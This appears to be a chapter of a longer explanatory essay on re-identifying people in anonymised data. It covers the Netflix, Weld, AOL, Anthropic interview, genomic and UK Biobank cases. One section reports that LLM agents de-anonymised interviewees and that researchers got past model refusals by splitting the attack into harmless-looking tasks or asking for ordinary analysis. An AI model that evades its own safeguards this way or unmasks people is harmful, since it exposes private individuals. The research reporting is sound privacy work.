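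Leads that large are very unlikely to be coincidences, but the researchers could not confirm the matches. They called the test a proof of concept and said that it did not indicate what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. Powar and Beresford also report others' criticisms that attackers may rarely find a second dataset so similar to the first, and that people who rate many films on Netflix are unusually likely to do so on IMDb as well.

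One matched user's Netflix record included ratings he had not posted on IMDb, among them ratings of political documentaries, films about Jesus and works with gay themes. The researchers inferred his politics from these ratings and made guesses about his religion. Such guesses can be wrong even when the person has been correctly identified, as with Arnold's medical searches.

Once a Netflix record has been linked to a name, it can also help identify anything its owner later writes anonymously. If they discuss the same films under a new pseudonym, someone could use the published ratings to trace the pseudonym back to them.

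### The second contest

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2010), in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper*, recall that they published a first draft of their paper two weeks after Netflix released the data, and that Netflix called their claims "absolutely without merit". In August 2009 the company announced a second contest. Lentini (2010), in *Netflix Cancels Contest On Privacy Concerns*, reported that the new file would have included gender and ZIP codes.

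The FTC's staff objected, and a law firm sued. Netflix cancelled the contest on 12 March 2010. In a letter closing the FTC's inquiry that day, Mithal (2010) recorded Netflix's promise to give any future dataset only to researchers who agreed by contract to limits on its use. This move from full publication to vetted access did not protect the 480,189 people in the first file, which was already public.

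Narayanan and Shmatikov were unhappy about the cancellation because they had wanted a safer contest. In their letter, they suggested an online system in which researchers could analyse the data without receiving a copy, with differential privacy to limit what the answers revealed. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky replied in a comment that people would scrape the data out of such a system, and that only contracts with small, vetted groups would work. The open contest had improved Netflix's predictions by 10%, and he guessed that ten hired teams would have managed 5% to 8%. If he was right, vetted access would have delivered half to four fifths of the improvement without the bad press.

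### The governor's hospital record

The dispute over how much such demonstrations prove goes back to 1997, when Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. A state agency had released insurance data on about 135,000 patients without their names, but with their birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Sweeney bought the voter list for Weld's home city of Cambridge for $20. Six people on it had his birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* also describes a separate study in which she estimated that the same three details single out 87% of Americans.

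Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argued that the voter list had not really identified Weld. It covered only 55% of Cambridge's residents, so the medical record could have belonged to an unregistered man with the same birthday and ZIP code. Barth-Jones estimated a 62% to 66% chance that no such man existed, based on the number of men of Weld's age in the area. News coverage of a kind few patients get made the match secure. Weld had collapsed at a public ceremony, and reporters had named the hospital, the date and the diagnosis.

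Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how to estimate whether a match is right when the data cover only part of a population. Their model learns from a sample how common each attribute is and which attributes tend to occur together. From this it estimates p, the probability that a random person has a given combination. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares it is

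(1 − p)^(n − 1)

For Weld this came to 58%, close to Barth-Jones's figure. But if Weld had one double, a man with the same details, an attacker who picked between them would be right half the time. Allowing for such lucky guesses, Rocher and colleagues put the chance that Sweeney had the right record at 77%. The same correction would raise Barth-Jones's estimate to about 80%. His estimate is also too low because it counts every man of Weld's age as a possible double, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. If 35% of these men were unregistered, the same share he gives for the city's adults, the chance that Weld had no double was about 85%.

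If the record had also shown that Weld had five children, the match would have been 99.8% certain. Rocher and colleagues estimate that an attacker with 15 demographic attributes could correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. Their estimate undermines the defence that a match in an incomplete dataset might always be somebody else. It doesn't show that attackers know 15 such facts about most people, although Powar and Beresford point out that attackers can now use several overlapping sources in place of the complete population list that Sweeney lacked.

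Barth-Jones's argument is stronger for data released under later rules. Since 2003, US health privacy law has offered the Safe Harbor standard, which requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail. It reduces the date of birth to the year and usually the ZIP code to its first three digits, which Weld would have shared with more than 7,000 men of his age. Barth-Jones also warns that removing more than necessary can distort the relationships in the data that medical researchers want to study.

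### How often attacks succeed

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) searched about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks in which someone had re-identified people. The average success rate was 26% of records across all attacks and 34% in attacks on health data. The 95% confidence intervals were very wide, at 5% to 48% overall and 0% to 74% for health data.

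The 34% figure is not much use as a forecast. It averages the success rates of five attacks. Two of them identified 79% of 550 people and 18 out of 20, while the other three each identified one or two people in thousands. Pooling the records from all five attacks gives about 0.3%. Neither figure measures how many people a determined attacker could have found, because some attackers stopped after one. Sweeney's work counts as 1 success in 135,000, and the AOL case as 1 in 657,000.

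Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met existing standards for removing identifying details. One used a sample of UK census records and produced few confirmed matches. The US health department commissioned the other, in which a team tried to match about 15,000 Safe Harbor records with a commercial database. The hospital system that supplied the records checked the results and found two correct matches, a rate of 0.013%. This is good evidence that Safe Harbor can protect against that kind of matching, but it is a single test that used the methods and outside data of its time.

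El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to say whether de-identification works. They advised data holders to keep using it alongside contracts that forbid re-identification. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added a missing disclosure that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics. All four authors also did paid consulting on de-identification.

Published attacks are a skewed sample, and their success rate could be too high or too low. Researchers who want to demonstrate a danger tend to choose weakly protected data, and journals may have little interest in failed attacks, which would push the published rate up. But people who re-identify others for gain have good reason to keep quiet, and data holders may hide embarrassing results. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a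 cancer registry, an attack the banker was unlikely to publish. They calculated that it would take 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate to lower their overall average significantly, and 65 with a 30% success rate to raise it significantly.

Private attacks occasionally become known. Powar and Beresford describe how someone identified a Catholic official by matching location data collected by the dating app Grindr to his home and workplace. Grindr called this technically infeasible, but the official resigned. If someone had used the same data for blackmail, the literature would have no record of it.

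Newer reviews have not settled the success rate. Powar and Beresford classify 94 attacks by what the attacker wants to learn, and argue that publishers should manage the risk because they can seldom rule it out. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) uses studies published up to November 2024 to grade a dataset's risk. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still relies on the 2011 review for the success rate. It adds that the academic literature describes no further re-identification methods for cases where the data holder admits only approved researchers and prevents them from linking the data to other sources. That favours vetted access, though outsiders also have fewer chances to attack such data and publish the results.

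Because the record is so incomplete, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, want data holders to show that nobody can link a release to individuals, rather than critics to show that somebody can. Applied strictly, their rule would end most public releases of detailed personal records, including many that would never have harmed anyone, because no holder can test a file against methods that don't exist yet. Under the opposite rule, Netflix was able to plan a second, more revealing release nearly three years after researchers had shown what was wrong with the first.

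## Interview transcripts published in 2025

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which people described their work in their own words. Within a day, a researcher had used language models to match some of them to scientific publications. The earlier attack on the Netflix ratings needed a table of films, star ratings and dates, and could not be applied to ordinary prose.

An AI interviewer based on Anthropic's language model Claude questioned each participant for 10 to 15 minutes about how they used AI at work. Anthropic (2025) wrote in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* that it found the participants through crowdworking platforms: 1,000 from a broad range of jobs, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. All of them consented to the public release of their transcripts. The company removed some identifying details and hoped that outside researchers would use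 the transcripts to study how people relate to AI.

Some participants had reason to care who read their answers. In Anthropic's analysis, 69% of the general group mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker told nobody about their process because they knew how a lot of people felt about AI.

### Matching scientists to their papers

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, tried to identify interviewees using only the scientists' transcripts. The AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. Li had a language model pick out the 24 transcripts that mentioned at least one publication. A more capable model with web search then looked for publications that fitted each description and graded its confidence in every candidate.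 Li repeated the search until no new match received the highest grade. Seven transcripts had a match with that grade, and she accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications.

Some of the six matched a thesis, which identifies the interviewee because it has a single author, while a paper with several authors only leaves a short list of candidates. In the case Li rejected, the project was probably still under review at a journal, but the model had found earlier papers by mostly the same team. She expects more interviews to become identifiable as such papers are published, so part of the auxiliary data for this attack did not yet exist when Anthropic published the transcripts.

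Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. At that price, Anthropic could have tried the attack once on every transcript before release for less than $625. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers run this kind of test before any irreversible release of data. The test would have covered only the models available that month, but those models could already find six matches.

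### What the participants had agreed to

On 5 December, Li wrote to Anthropic asking it to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to the participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then edited the dataset's description to clarify that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson defended the release on the same grounds in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), and added that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

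Li objects that Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process and that participants may reasonably have expected anonymity. The interviewer's script for the general group included the line "rest assured that anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Strictly, this promises only that Anthropic will not attach names, but few people would read it that way mid-conversation. Because the script was for the general group, it is weaker evidence about what the scientists believed.

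The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard to follow because the interview began by asking for the story of a research project. In several of Li's cases, no single answer identified the project, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough detail to do so. She told Northeastern University that people share information gradually and "may not fully realize what they have shared".

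If the participants agreed to the publication of raw transcripts, re-identification did not break a promise to them. But their consent was informed only to the extent that they understood what a stranger could do with a transcript, and Anthropic was in a much better position to know that. Some had admitted to doubts about their technical skills or criticised their colleagues, and others had described uses of AI that might break the rules of an employer or a journal.

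On the day it published the transcripts, Anthropic opened a much larger round of interviews on different terms. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people took part, and they knew beforehand that the company might publish their answers with personal information removed. Staff reviewed the selected quotations by hand before publication. This round began before Li complained, so it was not a response to her. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified answers or share interview data with selected researchers and journalists, depending on each participant's choices.

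Anthropic has also piloted a form of vetted access to users' conversations with Claude. It kept all the raw conversations on its own servers, and outside researchers never saw them. It reviewed the researchers' findings for privacy, potential misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in what they published. A similar arrangement could have protected the interviewees much better, but every study would have depended on the company's cooperation.

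### What a stronger method adds

Lermen and colleagues tested their own AI agent on 33 of the scientists, all of whom had talked about past research. The agent proposed names for 11 and refused or gave no name for the other 22. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine of the names correct, a precision of 82%, and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two. The agent's success rate across all 33 was 27%, close to Li's 25%. Neither team could be certain of its matches. A wrong match can also do harm, because the person named gets blamed for someone else's admissions.

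The agent's success depended heavily on how much people had revealed. The same approach had worked for two thirds of the 338 Hacker News users, whose descriptions still included employers, universities and colleagues' names. On Reddit, the agent found 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, many of whom wrote about software engineering in general terms.

It is hard to tell how much the language model and the search engine each contribute to an agent's success. To separate the two, Lermen and colleagues used their other method, which works on a fixed set of candidates instead of the open web. Its four stages are extracting a short profile from each person's posts, searching for similar profiles, reasoning about the most likely matches and calibrating the confidence in each. The table compares this method with the adapted Netflix attack on matching LinkedIn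 profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage doubles recall when the attacker tolerates one wrong name in ten, and increases it about tenfold when the limit is one in a hundred. Reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model is set to use before it answers, matters only at the stricter threshold. Better reasoning therefore helps most when an attacker needs to be nearly certain, as a blackmailer might.

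The 0.1% figure makes the older method look worse than it is. Its inventors designed it for film ratings, so Lermen and colleagues had to reduce people's careers to 332 yes-or-no attributes to use it. When they tested both methods on Reddit film discussions, starting from the same extracted reviews, recall at 99% precision was 0% with the older method and only 2.8% with the newer one.

On the original Netflix ratings, the gap is smaller still. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, drew 1,000 subscribers from the file and gave the attacker a few films per person, with errors in the ratings and dates. From two films, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 79% of the subscribers, one running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 identified 53%, and the classical method identified 56% to 60%, depending on its settings. From eight films, all of them identified at least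 97%. For data already in a table, the main gain is that the attacker no longer has to design an algorithm, because the agents worked from plain-language instructions.

Ko and colleagues also returned to the AOL search log. They excluded histories in which users had identified themselves, such as by searching for their own names, and picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web search named ten people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers chose the 40 histories for their clues, so the result doesn't show how often an agent could identify the average user. But an agent can now identify people in the log whom nobody is known to have identified in 2006.

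A larger crowd gives less protection than one might hope. With 1,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, the full method of Lermen and colleagues had a recall of 68.3% at 90% precision. With 89,000 it still had 55.2%, while search alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. They fitted a line to the results of the full method,

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in N costs about nine percentage points, which implies a recall of 45% among a million candidates and 27% among a hundred million. The second figure is a guess, because it assumes that the line continues to a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

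The researchers also split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles, with a year's gap between them, to avoid relying on people who had linked their own accounts. The method correctly matched about a third of these users at 99% precision. But two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one.

### The same attack with newer models

Li has since returned to the dataset in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which tried to identify all 1,250 participants. Wen and Li ran the search up to four times on each promising transcript and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the dataset, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a match is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

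To measure accuracy, Wen and Li needed interviews whose subjects they could identify, so they had a language model write 822 artificial ones from public web pages about real people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the subjects, and two of the five used open-weight models. Ordinary people would be harder to identify, because every subject here had web pages that matched the interview by design. On average, the set-ups confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

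Wen and Li can run each new model on the same interviews. In a sample of 143, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the subjects, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95%. This comparison exaggerates the pace of progress because the older model was small even when it was new, and the sample included only people whom at least one set-up had already identified. But a publisher who tested the interviews with GPT-4.1 Mini in 2025 would have missed more than half of the people at risk.

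Web search helped but was not essential. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of all the subjects without it, using only what they had learned in training. Someone could therefore run such an attack on their own computer, where no AI company or search engine operator would notice.

AI companies can try to make their hosted models refuse, but this is unreliable. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the sample fell from 75% to 22%. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, no longer gave any correct names, yet its searches still turned up the subject's name in 62% of cases. In her first study, Li got around such safeguards by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 test cases when asked for an ordinary analysis, with no mention of identification. Anyone who runs an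 open-weight model can leave the privacy instruction out.

### How far editing the text protects people

The usual way to anonymise text is to run software that finds and masks names, places and similar details. Wen and Li tried this on their sample, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85% of the interviews. The software changed only 0.4% of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

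*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested a more thorough approach on 53 real transcripts from the Anthropic dataset that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. A model with web search first finds details that could identify the speaker. Other models then mask those passages, write several vaguer replacements and keep the version that reveals least. To measure how much information the editing lost, the researchers counted how many combinations of a fact about the speaker and something the speaker said could still be recovered from the edited text.

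| Treatment of the 53 transcripts | Still identified, depending on the attacking model | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking software | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Targeted rewriting | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Targeted rewriting is the best of these compromises, but it loses about a quarter of the information that made the interviews worth publishing. Li and colleagues warn that stronger attackers may find clues missed by the models in their study.

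*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result with medical records. The researchers ran 13 detectors, including several language models, on 400 German hospital discharge letters, and replaced anything that at least one detector flagged as an identifier with a realistic substitute. Only one of 2,800 mentions of a person's name remained. In a newsletter post of the same name, Maier (2026) concluded that replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe" if the set of detectors is large enough.

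The researchers then tried to undo the replacement. They compared how often each substitute appeared against a public list of common names, but this identified nobody. They also tried to recognise people from the words around their names. The best test of this attack used 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron. Before the replacement, the attack picked the right person out of 3,697 for 72% of queries. Afterwards it succeeded for 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. The protection depended on detecting nearly all the identifying details. When the researchers replaced a detail only if two detectors agreed, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816.

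This caution also led the detectors to alter about 13% of the harmless words in the letters and 38% of those in the emails. The changes only slightly worsened the results of a program that extracted medications from the letters, but they would probably matter more to a historian reading the emails.

The results for the discharge letters are less reassuring than they look. The letters already lacked real names, so Maier and colleagues had to insert invented ones, and more than half of the people appeared in only one letter. Even before treatment, the attack based on surrounding words found the right person for under 3% of queries, so its failure afterwards is little evidence that the protection works. After treatment, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier of any kind.

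Language models had also memorized some of the published texts. For each English court judgment in a set, the researchers gave a model ten possible names for one person whose name had been replaced. The model picked the right name in 34% of cases when the replacement was a neutral label and in 11% when it was a false name. Guessing would be right in 10%. On a collection of news and other widely copied texts, the figures were 63% and 29%. On the discharge letters, which were never widely available, the model did no better than chance.

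These findings are compatible with the attacks on the interviews because the attackers used different methods. Maier and colleagues tested whether someone could recover a name from a list of candidates or from other documents in the same collection. None of their attackers searched the web for a person whose life matched the text, which is how Li found the scientists after Anthropic had removed identifying details. Discharge letters should resist that attack better than interviews, since scientists publish their projects but most patients do not publish an account of their illness. However, the treatment left all dates in the letters unchanged, and news reports of the date, the hospital and the diagnosis made the match to Governor Weld secure. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that dates can identify people and say that publishers should shift the dates before release.

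## Genetic and health data that were closed, reopened and leaked

To find the genetic causes of a disease, geneticists compare people who have it with people who don't. At hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where one letter of DNA commonly varies, they count how often each version, or allele, occurs in the two groups. Until 2008, many of them put the resulting tables online for anyone to download, because an average over a thousand patients seemed to reveal nothing about any one patient.

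### How an average gives away a member

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed that a study's table of allele frequencies can reveal whether a particular person took part (*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures Using High-Density SNP Genotyping Microarrays*, 2008). Their main interest was forensic, and their test could detect a person's DNA in a sample mixed from many people even when that person had supplied less than 0.1% of it. The same test works on a table of allele frequencies because the table also describes a mixture of many people's DNA.

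The attacker needs the target's own genetic data and a reference table for the general population. At each place in the genome, the test computes

|target − reference| − |target − study|

The target's value is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they carry zero, one or two copies of the allele. The result is positive when the target is closer to the study group than to the population.

Suppose an allele has a frequency of 30% in the population, and the target carries two copies. In a study of 1,000 people, the target's presence raises the expected frequency by 0.07 percentage points, while chance differences in who else joined typically shift it by about one point up or down. It is therefore almost impossible to detect the target from one position in the genome. Over many positions, the chance shifts tend to cancel out, while the target's presence always moves the expected frequencies slightly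 towards their own genotype.

For a simplified version of the test, the expected gap between a member's score and an outsider's, in standard deviations, is about

√(m / n)

where m is the number of independent places and n the number of people in the study. With 50,000 places and 1,000 people, the gap is 7, which settles the matter. With 10,000 people it is 2.2, and a threshold that catches half the members would also flag about one outsider in 80. With 100,000 people it is 0.7, and the test is nearly useless.

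The formula assumes that the reference table is accurate and that the target has the same ancestry as the people in it. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) found in *Needles in the Haystack* that the original test could wrongly identify many people as study participants when such assumptions were false. The attacker also needs the target's DNA profile, which few people could get in 2008. But anyone who had the profile and used it to place the target in the patient group would learn the target's diagnosis.

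### Ten years of restricted tables

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew its public tables at the end of August 2008, as the paper came out. The Wellcome Trust in Britain did the same. Scientists who wanted the NIH tables had to apply through their institution and wait for a committee to approve the use. NIH could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

On 1 November 2018 NIH reopened the tables of most studies to everyone, having concluded that the risk to participants was generally low and that wide access was valuable. For example, a doctor who finds a genetic variant in a sick child needs to know how common it is, since a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to be the cause of the illness.

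NIH kept controlled access for records of individual participants and for the tables of any study that the submitting institution marked as sensitive, for instance because its participants came from an isolated community or had a stigmatised condition. The exception for sensitive studies also makes sense statistically, because studies of isolated communities tend to be small, and the test works best on small groups. Biologists have proposed sorting pathogen data by danger in a similar way.

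The effect of the ten restricted years on research is poorly documented. Researchers faced paperwork and delay, but nobody can count the analyses they never began. The Exome Aggregation Consortium suggests how useful open tables are. It put allele frequencies from about 60,000 people online in 2014, and clinical laboratories came to rely on them to rule out harmless variants. The tables also show that the restriction was never complete. A group of that size protects its participants much better than the typical study of 2008 did.

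NIH had therefore learned something during the wait, and studies had grown. But another of the original protections, the difficulty of finding a target's DNA profile, had weakened. By 2018 millions of people had bought DNA tests from genealogy companies, and some had uploaded their results to websites where strangers could search for relatives, so an attacker was much more likely to find a target's profile. The reopened tables also included those of small studies that nobody had marked as sensitive.

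### Surnames, cousins and people who never consented

Genealogy databases can also help identify the person an anonymous genome came from. In many countries, a surname passes from father to son along with the Y chromosome. In *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) counted how many times certain short DNA sequences repeat on the Y chromosome in men's published genomes. They then searched two free genealogy databases, which listed surnames, for men with similar counts.

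Gymrek and colleagues estimated that their method would recover the right surname for about 12% of white American men and a wrong one for about 5%, with no answer for the rest. A surname alone seldom identifies anyone, but adding a year of birth and a state typically narrowed the search to about a dozen men. In a test on published genomes, they used obituaries and other public records to identify nearly 50 people in three families. NIH responded by moving the participants' ages behind access controls, which made the search harder for newcomers but not for anyone who had already saved the ages.

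A distant cousin's DNA can be enough to identify someone. In *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) studied 1.28 million customers of the genealogy company MyHeritage. About 60% of searches for people of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative. They predicted that a database covering only 2% of a population would include such a relative for nearly everyone in that population.

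A simple calculation shows why so small a share is enough. If a person has k relatives whom a test could detect, and each has an independent probability f of being in the database, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a person has 200 such relatives, a database that covers 0.5% of the population has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. At 2% coverage, the chance is 98%.

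An attacker who finds a target's third cousin still has to build a family tree and search its branches. Erlich and colleagues estimated that this would leave about 850 candidates on average. Knowing the target's sex, age to within five years and home to within 100 miles would reduce the list to 16 or 17. The researchers tried the method on a woman whose genome a research project had published without her name, and identified her in about a day.

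The cousin agreed to be found when joining a genealogy website, but the woman in the research project had no say in that decision. Her published genome, in turn, reveals something about her parents, siblings and children, who share about half of her DNA and may never have heard of the study. If she carries a variant that causes a hereditary disease, each of her children has a 50% chance of carrying it. Her consent form could cover her own risk, but getting consent from everyone affected would mean asking her extended family, including people not yet born.

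Outside databases can also shrink. Both of the databases that Gymrek and colleagues used have since closed, and in 2019 the website GEDmatch limited police searches to users who opt in. These changes make casual searches harder, but they don't stop someone from uploading another person's genome as their own, and the largest databases have kept growing. The privacy of people whose genomes are published therefore depends on whether their relatives, even cousins, add their own DNA to these databases over the coming decades.

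### Vetted researchers and their copies

UK Biobank, a charity that holds data on 500,000 British volunteers, never offered its records for public download. It recruited the volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has collected their genomes, hospital diagnoses, body scans and answers to questions about how they live. Rocher and Morley, in the *BMJ* editorial *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, report that the data has led to more than 18,000 scientific publications by over 22,000 researchers in 60 countries. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, credited the resource with discoveries about genes that affect the risk of heart disease and cancer, and new ways of predicting dementia.

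For the first 12 years of vetted access, UK Biobank sent approved researchers a copy of the data. It removed names and addresses, checked the researchers and their projects, and had their institutions sign a contract to keep the data secure and delete them when the project ended. But journals increasingly required researchers to publish their computer code, and some uploaded participants' data to GitHub along with it. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026), a letter from UK Biobank's chief executive to the volunteers, dates the first discovery of such data online to 2022. According to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, the charity sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove such files.

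The *Guardian* revealed the extent of the problem on 14 March 2026. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). A reporter found a volunteer's records, with her cooperation, from her month and year of birth and the details of one major operation.

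So little was needed because few people share the same combination of details. If 400,000 people were born over a span of 30 years, about 1,100 of them share each month of birth. If one in 200 has had a particular operation, five or six people remain, and the year of the operation usually identifies one of them. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target volunteered for UK Biobank can be less sure, for the reason Barth-Jones gave in the Weld case. But an attacker may know this, since people mention taking part in a study about as readily as they mention an operation.

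The takedown notices did not reach every copy. UK Biobank also had to ask a separate archive of computer code to remove files, after the *Guardian* mentioned the archive. UK Biobank (2026) conceded in a later report by its Oversight Committee that others may copy data from a public code site without its knowledge.

Collins assured the volunteers that after 14 years "we have no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". He argued that the volunteer in the article had supplied the facts that identified her, and that identifying anyone else would require similar personal information from another source. Every attack that links two sources, including the one on Weld, requires such information, so this requirement is no reason to think the risk is small. UK Biobank also might not hear of an unwilling identification, since someone who finds a neighbour's diagnosis in a downloaded file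 has no reason to report it.

Rocher and Morley accuse UK Biobank of playing down the exposure. Their editorial uses the 2019 study of incomplete datasets, which Luc Rocher led, to argue that records with common demographic and health details are often unique. They add that UK regulators regard data as personal, even without names, if someone could re-identify the people in it using public resources and ordinary investigative techniques. They worry more about public trust. Care.data, a plan for a central database of English patients' records, collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out of wider uses of their data. They argue that if this happened again, minority groups would probably suffer most, because these groups are already less willing to share data and medical AI would then work less well for them.

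The volunteers have so far been more forgiving than that comparison suggests. After the next incident, in April, UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 of them, and by 22 May it had confirmed 158 withdrawals, about one in 2,700. People who volunteered for research are probably more tolerant than patients whose doctors' records would have gone into Care.data by default. Some may also have realised that withdrawing stops new uses of their data but does not remove leaked copies.

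### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's staff found more than 160 related listings. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. UK Biobank admits that its report depends heavily on what the Chinese institutions told it, and that it has little means of checking what they said.

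The Next Web wrote in its headline that the volunteers' genomes were for sale. But the Oversight Committee describes the data as tables of health and other records, and says whole genome sequences had never been available for download.

Since 2024, most researchers had worked on UK Biobank's own online platform, a safer system that blocked downloads of the files it supplied. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked what those files contained. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings modified participants' records and downloaded them as results. In two of the three cases, according to the institutions, the person had not been approved and had used an approved person's login. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, and an independent expert who reviewed the incident thought the charity might never have known about them without the tip-off.

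The platform lacked a safeguard called an airlock, which checks everything that leaves a secure environment. UK Biobank had agreed in 2025 not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it had an airlock, but it left the other health data there without one. It estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and planned to have an automated system in 2027.

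An airlock does nothing about the copies that researchers downloaded earlier. UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Vetting reduces the risk from each user, but with so many users a leak was likely anyway. Even if each of the 1,500 institutions had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, the chance of at least one would be 78%, well above the 40% at which vetted access stopped being better than waiting in the two-period model.

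The charity's argument about genetic data is also weaker than it appears. Its report calls the risk of re-identification from a DNA sequence "relatively small" because an attacker would need a comparable sequence from another source that also named the participant. But Erlich and colleagues showed that a cousin's DNA can be enough to identify someone. UK Biobank advises participants to be careful about joining other genetic databases, but participants can't make that choice for their relatives. UK Biobank's contract forbids researchers from passing the data on, which restrains honest researchers but does little to stop someone willing to sell the data.

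### What closing the platform cost

At the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April, interrupting analyses that were running. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them to expect access again in early May. Some replied that they would miss deadlines for theses and funded projects. The closure affected researchers using the more secure system, while those with old downloads could keep working.

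*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) announced plans for a phased reopening of the platform from September and extended every project by six months. Researchers would not be able to download any results at first, and later in the year staff would check a limited number by hand. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* explained that, before readmitting anyone, the organisation wanted outside experts to confirm that the platform was secure and needed approval from the public bodies that supply health records. Institutions also had to show that they had deleted the data from finished projects.

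The platform had not reopened by the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that Collins announced on 22 October that a security firm had cleared the platform, but that the charity was still waiting for official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, mentioned a staged reopening but gave no date. UK Biobank was not accepting new projects and hoped to do so again in late 2026. It had also stopped adding data, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) put the next release in the first half of 2027.

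Building the airlock before moving thousands of projects to the platform would have delayed some research, but perhaps by less than this closure, which lasted more than half a year and affected everyone at once. UK Biobank could close the platform within hours, but deleting the older copies requires hundreds of institutions to cooperate.

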